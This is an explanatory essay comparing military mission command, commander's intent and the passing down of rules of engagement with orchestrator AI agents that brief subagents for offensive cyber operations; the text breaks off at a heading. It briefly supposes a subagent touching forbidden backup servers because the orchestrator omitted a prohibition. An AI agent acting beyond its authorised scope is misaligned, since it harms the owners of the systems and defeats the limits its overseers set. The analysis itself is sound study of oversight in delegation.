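# Mission Command and the Passing Down of Commander's Intent, from Military Echelons to AI Agents in Offensive Cyber Operations

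## What are mission command, commander's intent and an orchestrator agent?

Mission command is a way of commanding armed forces in which a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method largely to them. In detailed command, the opposite approach, the superior prescribes the method and keeps most decisions. Mission command depends heavily on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates rely on when the plan no longer fits the situation. Armies developed these ideas for human officers over about two centuries. Designers of AI systems now face a similar problem. In many of these systems, one AI agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and writes instructions for other agents, the subagents. Such systems could be used for offensive cyber operations, which involve breaking into or disrupting computers that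 belong to someone else.

### Who writes orders for whom

An army is made up of units inside larger units, and each level is called an echelon. Numbers differ between countries, but a platoon usually has about thirty soldiers under a lieutenant. Three or four platoons form a company, several companies form a battalion, and several battalions form a brigade of a few thousand people under a colonel or brigadier. Divisions and corps are above the brigade.

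Orders normally travel one echelon at a time. A brigade commander, with a staff of planning, intelligence and supply officers, writes an order for the battalion commanders. Each battalion commander studies it, makes a plan and writes a new order for the companies, and the company commanders do the same for their platoons. *Commander's Intent* (Straight, 1996), an article in a US Air Force journal, describes army commanders at every echelon as choosing the objectives and targets of the next commander down. By the time a platoon leader speaks to the soldiers, three officers in turn have reworked the brigade's order.

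The standard format has five paragraphs. The headings below come from the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), and other NATO armies use similar ones.

| Paragraph | Contents | Purpose, tasks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Situation | Enemy, friendly forces, ground | The higher commander's mission and intent, as background |
| 2. Mission | Who, what, when, where and why, usually in one sentence | The unit's own task and its immediate purpose |
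| 3. Execution | The plan | The commander's intent first, then the concept of operations, the tasks of each subordinate unit, and coordinating instructions, which carry many of the limits |
| 4. Sustainment | Supply, transport, medical care | |
| 5. Command and signal | Where the commander will be, who takes over, communications | |

A brigade that has to cross a river might give one battalion the task of seizing a bridge by dawn so that the tanks can cross. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the battalion can no longer carry out the task, but the purpose still holds, and a battalion commander who has understood it starts looking for a ford. In the battalion's order to its companies, the brigade's reason for wanting the bridge moves up to paragraph 1 as background, and each company gets a new task with a narrower purpose of its own.

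Limits are more scattered. Rules of engagement, which state when, where and against whom a unit may use force, normally sit among the coordinating instructions or in an annex. Boundaries between units appear on the map that goes with the order. The intent works as a limit too, since the US Army treats it as marking how far a subordinate's initiative may go. (US joint doctrine also separates constraints, which require an action, from restraints, which forbid one.)

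An order that follows mission command is deliberately short. It states the results to achieve but not how to achieve them, and it never repeats what the force's standing procedures already cover, so a reader who does not know those procedures would find large gaps in it.

### From Jena to present doctrine

In October 1806 Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena, and officers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau began reforming it. (The US manual misdates the battle to 1809.) The reformers and their successors came to accept that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster to threats and opportunities if they had the authority to decide. According to the article *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the main cause of this shift was technical, because the distances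 and speeds of nineteenth-century war had made it impossible for one person to control a battle directly.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, made the idea routine. He held that no plan reaches with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He thought commanders should issue only the most essential orders, giving the principal objective and the specific missions, and leave tactical detail to their subordinates. In his view, a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more than one person can do. After the wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote this approach, usually called *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its 1888 regulations. The superior gave a goal, the resources and a time limit, and the subordinate had a duty to act within the superior's intent, even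 if that meant departing from earlier directives.

American commanders had worked in a similar way without the German word. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston, push into the interior and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left Sherman free to do this in his own way but asked to see his plan. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, set out that plan. It also showed that he understood the purpose of the wider campaign, because he said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against a third Union general, Nathaniel P. Banks.

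Formal adoption took much longer. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2012) describes mission command and detailed command as the two basic concepts of command, and mission command as the style the Army has preferred since the 1980s. The Army then extended the term to cover a philosophy, a staff function and the supporting computer systems. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) reports that the resulting ambiguity led the Army to narrow the term again. Since the 2019 edition, it has meant a way of commanding that lets subordinates make decisions and adjust their own tasks to a degree "appropriate to the situation".

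The last four words of that definition matter because different situations call for different degrees of control. The landing phase of an air assault needs exact timing and tight control, while a pursuit benefits from subordinates' initiative. The US Army lists considerations that call for more or less control, including the level of risk, the unit's training, trust, the rules of engagement and how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is. Mission command and detailed command are thus two ends of a scale, and a commander may move along it within a single operation. At any point on the scale, the commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for what subordinates do with it.

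NATO's top-level doctrine, *AJP-01*, also makes mission command its command philosophy and sums it up as centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* fairly objects to this kind of formula because execution is also decentralised in the Russian system, which the article treats as the model of detailed command. The phrase therefore means little unless the superior centralises only the intent. NATO's longer text adds that, depending on how far the commander trusts them, subordinates decide where to put their main effort, what risks to take and how to synchronise their activities.

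### What a statement of intent contains

The US Army borrows its definition of commander's intent from joint doctrine, which applies to all the US services: a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired military end state. The statement should help subordinates achieve the result the commander wants without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned. It may have three parts:

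- **Purpose.** This is broader than the "why" in paragraph 2 and links the unit's operation to what the higher commander is trying to do.
- **Key tasks.** These are things the force as a whole must do. They are not assignments for any particular unit.
- **End state.** This describes the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, for the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and civilians.

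The whole statement of intent should fit in a brief paragraph, and soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it. Commanders write it themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that he wrote only the intention in his operation orders and left the rest to others.

The list leaves out method, and the US Army argued for years about whether it should. Ryan describes the dispute in *Initiative and Intent*, a December 1997 monograph. The Army's 1993 operations manual confined intent to purpose and end state, but the Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, went on teaching a version that also included method and acceptable risk. Most commanders in the field followed the college, and their intent statements grew into summaries of the entire plan. Lieutenant General L. D. Holder ordered a rewrite,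 and the 1997 staff manual excluded method, which belonged in the concept of operations, and risk, which the commander's planning guidance already covered.

That manual nearly left out purpose as well, because some of its writers thought it repeated the mission paragraph, but it kept purpose as an option. Ryan considered this a serious mistake because he thought the overarching purpose was the most important thing the statement could give a subordinate who has to act without orders. He also expected the term "key tasks" to mislead. A commander might write that the force must breach the enemy's defences, destroy the reserve and pass the main attacking force through. Ryan preferred to state results, such as an open flank for the main attack and an enemy unable to counterattack from the west. A subordinate who finds an undefended gap can achieve those results without breaching anything. The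 2019 definition puts purpose first again but keeps the term "key tasks".

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which deals mainly with large joint headquarters, requires somewhat more. A commander's initial intent has no fixed format, but it must at least give the purpose of the main activities, indicate whether they run at the same time or in sequence, identify the risks the commander accepts or refuses, and relate all this to the higher-level objectives. Sequence is a small part of method, and risk is what the US writers of 1997 took out. The line about risk may matter a good deal to someone who has only the statement to go on, because purpose and end state describe success but not what the commander would refuse to sacrifice for it.

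British wording is closer to the American. The Centre for Army Leadership (2024), a British Army body, describes leaders who grant "freedom of action, with a reason why and within a clear intent". The British field manual also prescribes a structure for the intent statement, but it seems to be little used. A contributor to Wavell Room (2021), a British defence website, wrote that in his limited experience he had hardly ever seen it used, and complained that the manual's distinction between "end-state" and "outcome" was too fine for soldiers.

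### Agents, context windows and cyber operations

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then takes in the longer text and writes its next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it.

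The context window is the most text that the model can take in at one step. It has to hold the instructions, the task and the record of what the agent has done. Training gives the model general knowledge, but anything particular to the job must be in the window or available through a tool. Long jobs fill even large windows, and the software then cuts or condenses the older text. If an instruction is lost in the process, it stops influencing the agent's actions.

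An orchestrator receives a task from a person, divides it and writes a brief for each part. Each subagent typically starts with its own context window, which contains the brief, some standing instructions from the system's designers and little else. It runs its own loop and returns a report, often a short one, and the orchestrator combines the reports or sends out new briefs. Several parts of a job can then run in parallel, and most of the detail stays out of the orchestrator's context window. The orchestrator and subagents may well run on the same model, in which case they differ only in their tools and the text in their context windows. Some designs allow subagents to brief further subagents, which adds echelons.

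An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to enter, manipulate, disrupt or damage systems that belong to someone else. NATO counts cyberspace as one of its five operational domains, alongside sea, land, air and space. Armed forces distinguish offensive operations from the defence of their own networks, and often from espionage, although spying and sabotage may require the same access. Criminals also break into networks, as do security testers hired by the owner. Military units and testers work under an authorisation that sets the scope, meaning the systems and accounts they may touch and the actions they may take. Many of the technical steps are the same whoever takes them, so it matters a great deal that the scope reaches the person or software carrying them out.

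### The comparison

In both military orders and agents' briefs, a purpose and its limits pass through intermediaries who rewrite them. A battalion commander writes a new order rather than simply forwarding the brigade's to the platoons, and an orchestrator often writes its subagents new briefs rather than forwarding the person's full instructions. Each new text is fitted to one part of the job, so its writer chooses what to keep. Suppose a person authorises a test of a company's network and forbids any contact with the backup servers. If the orchestrator's brief to a subagent gives a range of addresses but omits the prohibition, the subagent works without that limit, however clearly the person stated it.

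The chain of command varies in depth in both militaries and agent systems. In the US Air Force that Straight described in 1996, a central operations staff wrote a tasking order that assigned missions to formations as small as two aircraft and bypassed the wing, group and squadron commanders. An orchestrator with a single layer of subagents is closer to that arrangement than to the long path from brigade to platoon.

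*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* is mostly about AI that helps human commanders decide, whereas an orchestrator system uses AI as both the subordinate and the intermediate commander. Officers fill the gaps in a short order with what they learned in the same schools and exercises, and with trust that the US Army describes as growing over time through shared experience. Two agents that run on the same model share the same training, but a newly started subagent has no record of the conversation in which a person explained the task unless the orchestrator passes it on.

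## How is intent meant to travel down several echelons?

An officer who receives an order often has only a few hours to turn it into new orders for the next level down. Armies teach a procedure for this because the purpose can get lost each time an order is rewritten. The subordinate receives the order, studies the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, sorts the tasks, restates the mission, writes an order for the level below and explains the plan to the superior. A battalion has a staff to share this work, but a company has almost none. US Army planners therefore use a longer or shorter method depending on their staff, their time and how familiar the problem is.

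In an invented example, a division is about to attack the town of Marden. The enemy keeps a reserve of tanks to the east, behind a range of hills that only two roads cross. The division commander tells one brigade to hold those tanks off. The brigade commander assigns a battalion to each road, and the battalion on the northern road sends B Company to a hill that overlooks the road.

| Level | Task | Purpose | End state the commander wants |
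|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Keep the enemy's tank reserve east of the hills until 1800 | So that the division can take Marden without an attack on its flank | Tanks still east of the hills, and both roads fit for the division's supply trucks that night |
| Battalion | Block the northern road until 1800 | So that the tank reserve cannot cross the hills in the north | Battalion in control of the road and able to hold it overnight |
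| B Company | Seize Hill 214 by 0500 | So that no enemy vehicle can get through on the northern road | Company on the hill, with its anti-tank missiles covering the road |

### From one order to the next

Each unit's purpose in the table comes from the task of the unit above. B Company takes the hill to close the road, the battalion closes the road to keep the tanks behind the hills, and the brigade keeps them there to protect the division. The US Army calls this nesting and expects each commander's intent to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. B Company's commander therefore studies the brigade's intent as well as the battalion's.

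Reading two levels up also guards against errors in rewriting. If the battalion commander has misread the brigade's intent, B Company's commander can compare the two versions, provided that the battalion's order copies the brigade commander's words exactly. This protection doesn't extend to the division's intent, which is three levels up. The supply trucks are the division's concern, and B Company knows about them only because the brigade commander included them in the brigade's end state.

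The company commander then sorts the tasks into three kinds:

- **Specified tasks** are the ones the order states outright, such as seizing the hill and reporting its capture.
- **Implied tasks** do not appear in the order, but the unit has to do them to succeed. B Company must cross a stream and clear a farm from which defenders could fire on the slope, although nobody at battalion has written a word about either.
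- **Essential tasks** are specified or implied tasks without which the mission fails. Here the essential task is seizing the hill.

Implied tasks require judgement, because the subordinate adds something that the superior never wrote. The Sri Lanka Navy's *Navy Planning* warns commanders against making assumptions about issues the higher headquarters' directive does not address, and tells them to seek clarification where it is unclear. The company commander can infer from the task and the ground that the company must cross the stream, but ought to ask whether it may move a family out of the farmhouse, because the task and the ground do not settle that.

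The restated mission contains the essential task and its purpose: B Company seizes Hill 214 by 0500 in order to stop enemy vehicles on the northern road. The commander then writes the company's order. One platoon will clear the farm so that the others can climb without being fired on from the side, another will take the summit, and the last will bring up the missiles. The US Army wants every such task to include who, what, when, where and why, with particular emphasis on why. Practice elsewhere is looser, and the Sri Lanka Navy accepts that lower tactical units may have only tasks. A platoon told only to clear the farm cannot tell, if it finds the farm empty, whether it should stay there or move on.

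### Confirmation brief, backbrief and rehearsal

Before anyone moves, the superior has several chances to check how the subordinates have understood the order. The definitions below come from *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the US Army office that collects practical experience. The misunderstandings come from the invented example.

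| Check | When it happens | What subordinates explain or show | A misunderstanding it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation brief | Immediately after they receive the order | The commander's intent, their own task and purpose, and how their mission relates to other units' missions | B Company's commander thinks the hill is for watching the road |
| Backbrief | While they are planning | How they intend to accomplish the mission | The commander knows the road must be closed but means to leave the heavy missiles behind to climb faster |
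| Combined arms rehearsal | After they have issued their own orders | How their plans fit together and serve the higher commander's intent | B and C Companies both plan to use the same stream crossing at 0300 |

A confirmation brief takes place before the subordinate has a plan, so it cannot expose a bad one, and the subordinate can pass it by repeating the commander's words. A backbrief is harder to pass that way because the subordinate has to turn the purpose into actions, as Sherman did in his 1864 reply to Grant. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also expects a backbrief to reveal problems in the higher commander's own concept. Conflicts between two sound plans are likely to stay hidden until somebody lays the plans side by side, often on a scale model of the ground, which the newsletter describes as the most popular rehearsal technique.

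Rehearsals come late, however, when the platoons already have their orders, so a correction means another round of orders at every level below. Rehearsing from the brigade down is easier to schedule, but company commanders then arrive at the higher rehearsal without having tried out their own plans. Rehearsing from the bottom up solves that problem. A battalion commander rarely has time to attend every company's rehearsal, so the newsletter suggests going to the most important one and sending the operations officer and the senior sergeant to the others, with authority to adjust the plan.

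The names of these checks vary more than the table shows. In an earlier publication, the Center for Army Lessons Learned used "backbrief" for two events, one before subordinates left the meeting where they received the order and one after they had made their plans. Marine Corps University's *Brief Purpose* puts the comparison of plans in the confirmation brief. So when a unit reports that it held a backbrief, it may mean only that someone repeated the mission aloud.

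*Backbriefs*, an appendix on coordinating artillery with the movement of troops, warns that a backbrief identifies fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal and that many task forces rely on backbriefs alone. This is the judgement of practitioners, without figures, but it is plausible. If both commanders wrongly believe that the company can wade the stream, a conversation between them is unlikely to correct the mistake.

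### When the company's task becomes impossible

At 0400, B Company's lead platoon finds far more infantry on Hill 214 than anyone expected, behind a newly laid minefield. The company cannot take the hill, and jamming has cut its radio link to the battalion. The purpose is still to stop enemy vehicles from getting through on the northern road. Cases like this are why *Creating Effective Command and Control*, a chapter of the US Marine Corps manual *Command and Control*, ranks the reason for a task above the task itself.

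Two kilometres to the west, nearer Marden, the same road crosses a narrow bridge in a gorge. If B Company blocks the gorge, it achieves what the battalion commander wanted from the hill. This fits the battalion's purpose because the gorge is still inside the hills, and the battalion's task specifies the hour until which the block must last. The quickest way to close the road would be to blow up the bridge. The company's and battalion's purposes would allow that, but the brigade's end state would not, because the supply trucks need the road that night. B Company's commander therefore lays mines that engineers can lift later and covers them with missiles. An officer who had read only the battalion commander's intent might well have destroyed the bridge.

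The US Army sets out when a subordinate may depart from orders in this way. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. If time permits, they report the new situation and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach the commander, or would miss an opportunity by waiting, they must act. They have to consider whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. In the gorge, B Company is still bound by the rules of engagement. Its commander sends a runner to C Company, which was counting on friendly troops on Hill 214 to protect its flank, and keeps trying to reach the battalion.

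Finney and Klug's *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (2016) includes a diagram of this freedom by Jim Dubik, a retired American general. A large box stands for the purpose, end state and limits that higher headquarters set, and a smaller box inside it stands for the commander's intent. The commander's ideal solution is a point in the middle of the smaller box. A subordinate's solution may lie near a corner and still be acceptable, and the distance between the two points is the risk the commander takes on. In this diagram, the minefield in the gorge is near a corner. Blowing up the bridge would stop the tanks equally well but fall outside the smaller box.

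The purposes of higher echelons stay relevant longer than those of lower ones, but they give less guidance. If the enemy tanks turn south, B Company's purpose and its battalion's matter much less, while the brigade still wants the tanks kept behind the hills. The company cannot tell from that alone whether to march into another battalion's area, where it might block a road or come under fire from its own side. It needs new orders more than a broader statement of intent.

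The US Army's manual uses the invasion of Sicily in July 1943 as a historical example. American paratroopers were to form a buffer zone ahead of the troops landing by sea, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked nearby enemy forces, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks. Some German reports overstated their strength tenfold. The paratroopers could no longer carry out tasks tied to particular places, but they could still shield the landing from almost anywhere. The manual does not record what each group knew of the commander's intent, so the example is better evidence for initiative than for written statements of intent. Lawrence Shattuck's experiment with serving officers tested more directly whether subordinates act as their commander intended.

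### What a short order leaves unsaid

B Company's order can be short because its commander already knows a great deal. "Seize" has a fixed meaning in US doctrine, so the commander knows that the company must take the hill by force and keep possession of it. The order doesn't need to include instructions to post sentries, look after the wounded and treat prisoners lawfully.

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, distinguish explicit intent, which the commander says or writes, from implicit intent, which goes unspoken because shared training, tradition and culture supply it. They write in their foreword to Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008) that their interest in the subject began in 1994, when they found that research on command and control dealt almost entirely with information and communication systems. They then spent a year with junior and senior commanders,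 who saw such systems as useful but not very important to success. The commanders cared more about human skills and thought it indispensable to formulate and express intent correctly.

The US Marine Corps' manual *Command and Control* observes that information is somewhat delayed at every point it passes through, and somewhat distorted because people interpret events differently. Short orders that rely on implicit intent reduce this problem by leaving less to transmit. People who share a perspective can coordinate with very few words, as jazz musicians do when they improvise together, and the Marine Corps regards this ability as the product of a common ethos and repeated practice. The Marine Corps Association's *Implicit Communications* ties decentralised control directly to this ability. Coleman (1991), in *Comprehension or Confusion*, takes from the historian Martin van Creveld three conditions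 for decentralised command, none of which a well-written statement of intent provides: uniform thinking, reliable action, and complete confidence between superiors and subordinates.

How much of his intent a commander must spell out can depend on how much he shares with his subordinates. Irion and Callison's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* presents two British commanders, Horatio Nelson and William Slim, as models of simple intent, but their subordinates were very different. Before the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson made sure his captains understood his objectives and told them that no captain could do very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. Once the fighting began, brief flag signals were enough, and captains who could not see the flags were free to engage as they thought best. Nelson could leave much unsaid because his captains were all officers of one navy, with a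 common profession and language. Slim could assume much less, because his army in Burma included British, Gurkha, Burmese, African, American and Chinese troops. He set three priorities, repeated them at every level of his command, visited the front regularly and explained his intent to subordinate commanders in their own languages, through interpreters where necessary.

Implicit intent does not appear on the page, so an order looks equally complete to its writer whether or not the reader has the background to fill its gaps. The US Army warns that shared understanding is perishable and that commanders cannot assume it exists. In a chapter of *Command Intent*, Colonel Bernd Horn accepts that mission command may not suit inexperienced people or subordinates from some coalition forces, because they may lack the necessary training or knowledge. A commander with such subordinates has to write longer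 orders or keep more of the decisions. Backbriefs also help, since a subordinate's plan may reveal an assumption that neither side thought to mention. But in 2008, Pigeau and McCann still listed as open questions whether researchers can measure intent and what the signs of poorly understood intent are.

### The directed telescope

Checks made beforehand cannot show a commander what happens to the intent once an operation begins. Routine reports come up the same chain that carried the orders down, and each headquarters along the way may delay or soften them. Commanders have therefore long used their own observers, who look at selected events and report directly to them. Van Creveld calls this practice the directed telescope. The observer may be a trusted officer or, in the Marine Corps' definition, a sensor. Commanders may use one to watch the enemy, the ground or their own troops.

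*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces the method from Alexander the Great to the Second World War. Napoleon found that his subordinates' routine reports lacked detail and were often biased, especially about morale and leadership. He sent young officers to inspect whole corps and report on everything from the artillery to the hospitals and the rumours going round. These officers also had to understand Napoleon's intent well enough to answer commanders' questions about it. They gave him both a check on his subordinates' reports and a second way to pass his intent down.

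Such observers can badly damage trust. In the First World War the French commander Joseph Joffre attached captains and majors to subordinate headquarters, where they inspected units and checked that his orders were carried out. Many commanders lost their posts after adverse reports from these much younger men. Griffin judges that the system still improved understanding of orders up and down the chain, but commanders who fear such visits have good reason to hide problems. The Germans took a gentler approach. Their general staff officers visited the front every week, each with an assigned sector and a questionnaire about morale, supply and fortifications. Over time the units came to accept these officers and spoke to them more candidly.

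The British army tried to deal with the problem with rules in the Second World War. Its Phantom service placed small radio patrols with forward headquarters that reported directly to higher commands, and many host commanders took the patrols for spies. Phantom officers had virtually no authority over the units they visited. They had to transmit facts without their own conclusions and name the source of every message, usually the host unit's commander or a staff member. Intermediate headquarters received the same messages at the same time. Griffin reports that most Allied commanders accepted the patrols as the war went on, partly because Phantom was often their only reliable source.

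Griffin chose his cases based on what one college's library held, and he wrote as an advocate of the method, so his comparison cannot show which rule made the difference. It does suggest that observers damage trust less when they cannot punish anyone and when the people they observe can see their reports. The Marine Corps takes the compatible view that directed telescopes should supplement the regular reports, not replace them. When urgent information has to skip a level, the Corps expects both the sender and the receiver to inform the bypassed headquarters afterwards.

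## How are limits on action passed down the chain of command?

Orders set limits as well as a purpose. JP 5-0, the US manual on joint planning, defines a constraint as a requirement from higher command that dictates an action, and a restraint as one that prohibits an action. Both are operational limitations, which also include rules of engagement, diplomatic agreements, and political or economic conditions in the countries concerned.

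A fictional message in the US standing rules of engagement (Department of Defense, 2023, partly redacted) contains both a constraint and a restraint. In it, two US allies, Purple and Yellow, are fighting over their border. US forces must warn American merchant ships and direct them away from the fighting, which is a constraint. The forces must also stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts, which is a restraint. If a neighbouring country refused to let US warships refuel in its ports, that would also be an operational limitation, even though no superior had ordered or forbidden anything.

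Outside joint doctrine, people use these words much more loosely. In ordinary English a constraint is any limit, and AI papers mostly follow that usage. In those papers, "violated a constraint" often means that an agent did something forbidden, which in joint terms is a breach of a restraint. US Army planning manuals also use "constraint" for both required and forbidden actions, and even the standing rules describe commanders as "constrained" by restrictive measures.

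### Where a staff finds the limits and where it writes them

A headquarters collects the limits on its actions during mission analysis, the planning stage in which it also sorts its tasks. The standing rules require the staff to read the rules themselves, any regional version, the extra measures that higher headquarters has already approved, and higher headquarters' plans. The staff must also consider US and international law, the host country's law, UN Security Council resolutions and the rules of any coalition partners. Later, when comparing possible plans, the staff works out which ones need an authority that a higher commander holds, and how each would fare if that commander refused.

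The staff then writes the limits into several parts of the order, mostly well away from the commander's intent. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army reference for military lawyers, tells drafters to keep phase lines and other map-based controls on movement out of the rules of engagement, although both may appear in the coordinating instructions. Safety rules for particular weapons may go in the unit's standing procedures. The rules of engagement also should not restate the law of armed conflict at length, though a commander may use them to stress a point that matters for the operation, as was done for cultural property in the 1991 Gulf War.

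This keeps the rules short enough to remember. But a subordinate who reads only the commander's intent will miss most of the prohibitions, since intent statements seldom name what to avoid. The rules may also change after the order has gone out, especially in the first days of an operation, so the *Operational Law Handbook* tells lawyers to check earlier message traffic for any changes they missed. Each headquarters numbers its rules messages in series, so an officer who holds numbers four and six knows to look for number five.

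### How rules of engagement descend

American rules of engagement begin with a standing baseline, which commanders then tailor to the mission, the place and the threat, as *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains. The baseline dates from 1994, and the current edition took effect in June 2005. The combatant commands are four-star headquarters, such as the one that oversees operations in the Middle East. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, they derive the orders for their own theatres from the standing rules. A task force commander then adds to those orders, and so do the commanders below.

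Limits on action are passed down mainly through supplemental measures, a numbered list of permissions and restrictions. Each measure's number shows who may issue it. Most of the list is still secret, but a few examples are readable in the Department of Defense copy.

| Numbers | Who may issue the measure | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Permits something otherwise off limits | 009: protect designated foreign nationals during an evacuation |
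| 100–199 | A combatant commander, unless the Secretary withholds the power | Permits something otherwise off limits | 110: use riot control agents |
| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless higher authority withholds the power | Restricts what units may do | 257: stay a stated distance from a coast |

A unit must assume that the actions in the top two rows are forbidden unless told otherwise. It may assume that almost any other action is allowed, because the standing rules let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic that no measure restricts. The *Operational Law Handbook* gives the example of artillery or mortar fire that nobody on the firing side can observe. If the combatant commander's rules do not restrict such fire, units may use it, and a task force commander who wants to limit it has to add a measure to the message sent to subordinate units.

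So if a staff officer leaves that line out by mistake, the units below gain an authority that nobody meant to give them. Under the separate rules for the use of force inside US territory, an omission would instead take an authority away, because weapons and tactics that those rules do not approve need the Secretary's approval.

Commanders at every level may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them, and any rules they write must comply with those of their seniors. If they restrict something that the Secretary of Defense has approved, they must notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. Senior commanders sometimes forbid their subordinates to make further changes. But no rule can remove a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit, although that commander may limit how individual members defend themselves.

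The rule gives the top of the chain some assurance that nobody below will deliberately widen what it authorised. It does less to prevent excessive caution. If four headquarters each add a restriction, the platoon may end up with far less freedom than the Secretary intended, which is presumably one reason the Secretary wants to be told about restrictions.

A superior may also permit an action but reserve the decision to take it. In the campaign against Islamic State, the rules of engagement required the coalition's most senior commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, to approve certain strikes. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, infers that these were the strikes that posed a high risk to civilians. The US Defense Department reasons that senior commanders probably understand the wider situation better and have more resources for taking precautions. Townsend could not delegate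 this power until US Central Command changed the rules in December 2016, and he then did so. A subordinate therefore needs to know which decisions are reserved for someone else and whether that person may delegate them.

Soldiers also hear about limits informally. On 2 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that "no stupid rules of engagement" would affect the US operation against Iran. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) called such remarks concerning because he had earlier weakened the posts and mechanisms meant to ensure that US forces obey the laws of war. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that in June the head of Central Command reminded his commanders in writing of their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman described the memo as one of many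 general reminders. Neither statement was a rule of engagement, but an officer may well remember both when interpreting an unclear rule.

### Asking for more authority

A commander at any level who finds the rules unclear, too restrictive or otherwise unsuitable may ask for supplemental measures. A lawyer often drafts the request, with much help from the operations staff. The request has to include the reason the unit needs the measure, for instance that the people who wrote the rules could not have foreseen its mission. The request then goes up the chain of command to someone with the power to approve it, and any headquarters on the way may turn it down.

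In one of the sample messages, a task force asks to use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect its people and buildings. Its one-sentence justification is a high rate of indiscriminate crime in the area. The message goes to a combatant commander, with copies to twenty other offices, including the Secretary of Defense's. The *Operational Law Handbook* advises lawyers to stay in close touch with their counterparts at higher headquarters, who can often tell them that a request is hopeless or that the unit already has the authority it wants.

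Until an answer comes, the existing rules apply, which makes a limit different from a task. With no radio link, B Company's commander was free to block the gorge instead of taking Hill 214. But if the rules had reserved the laying of mines to the brigade commander, B Company could not have mined the gorge on its own initiative, however well the mines would have served the purpose. Such rules exist partly to ensure that commanders in the field follow national policy when they cannot reach anyone to ask.

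### Why limits survive rewording less well than purposes

Suppose a pumping station beside the northern road supplies Marden with water, and the division forbids artillery and mortar fire near it until evening, when the civilian staff will have left. The table shows what might happen to B Company's purpose and this restraint as officers rewrite them for the platoons.

| Original | Rewritten version | What changes |
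|---|---|---|
| Purpose: no enemy vehicle can get through on the northern road | Keep the northern road shut to the enemy | Very little |
| Restraint: no artillery or mortar fire within 500 metres of the pumping station before 1800 | Avoid artillery fire near the pumping station | Mortars, the distance and the hour disappear, and a ban becomes advice |
| The same restraint | No artillery or mortar fire within 500 metres of the waterworks | The ban may now cover a reservoir as well, and it never ends |

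If an officer shortens "no artillery fire within 500 metres of the pumping station" to "avoid artillery fire near the pumping station", a platoon leader can't work out the missing distance from anything on the ground. A platoon leader can often repair a clumsy summary of a purpose, however, by checking it against the company's task, the map and the neighbouring units' orders.

Knowing the reason for a limit helps in cases its wording does not cover. Under the standing rules, supplemental measures should therefore include enough of the policy behind them for commanders to handle the unexpected. According to the Purple and Yellow message, both countries are allies and US forces must stay completely neutral. A ship's captain could infer from this that escorting Purple's warships would be wrong, but could not infer the 50-mile figure.

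A later message in the same invented crisis lifts the 50-mile limit, yet its fourth paragraph still reads "remain outside 50 NM Yellow and Purple coasts", apparently because the format uses that paragraph to list measures that no longer apply. Further down, a sentence in plain English confirms that ships may now go closer. If a staff officer copied the line from the fourth paragraph into a new order without its context, crews would go on obeying a limit that their superiors had cancelled.

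The *Operational Law Handbook* tells drafters to avoid qualified language so that soldiers can understand, remember and apply the rules under stress. It also acknowledges that qualifications are often necessary, and suggests putting each one in its own sentence. The qualifications on a restraint are usually the distance, the time and the exceptions, which are the details a busy officer is most likely to cut.

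Limits can also apply to method, which mission command otherwise leaves to the subordinate. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on authorities notes that an authority can define how a unit acts as well as what it does. A commander who has been told to choose the method can easily mistake a ban on one method for a suggestion, particularly if someone has softened the wording.

Superiors find it hard to tell whether subordinates have received a restraint. The battalion can see whether B Company has taken the hill, but if no shell lands near the pumping station, the company may have obeyed the ban on firing there, or it may never have heard of the ban and had no reason to fire. A backbrief may not settle this, because a sound plan may never come close to the limit. The battalion commander would have to ask directly, for example, what the company would do if enemy infantry took cover beside the pumping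 station.

### Legal text or scenario training

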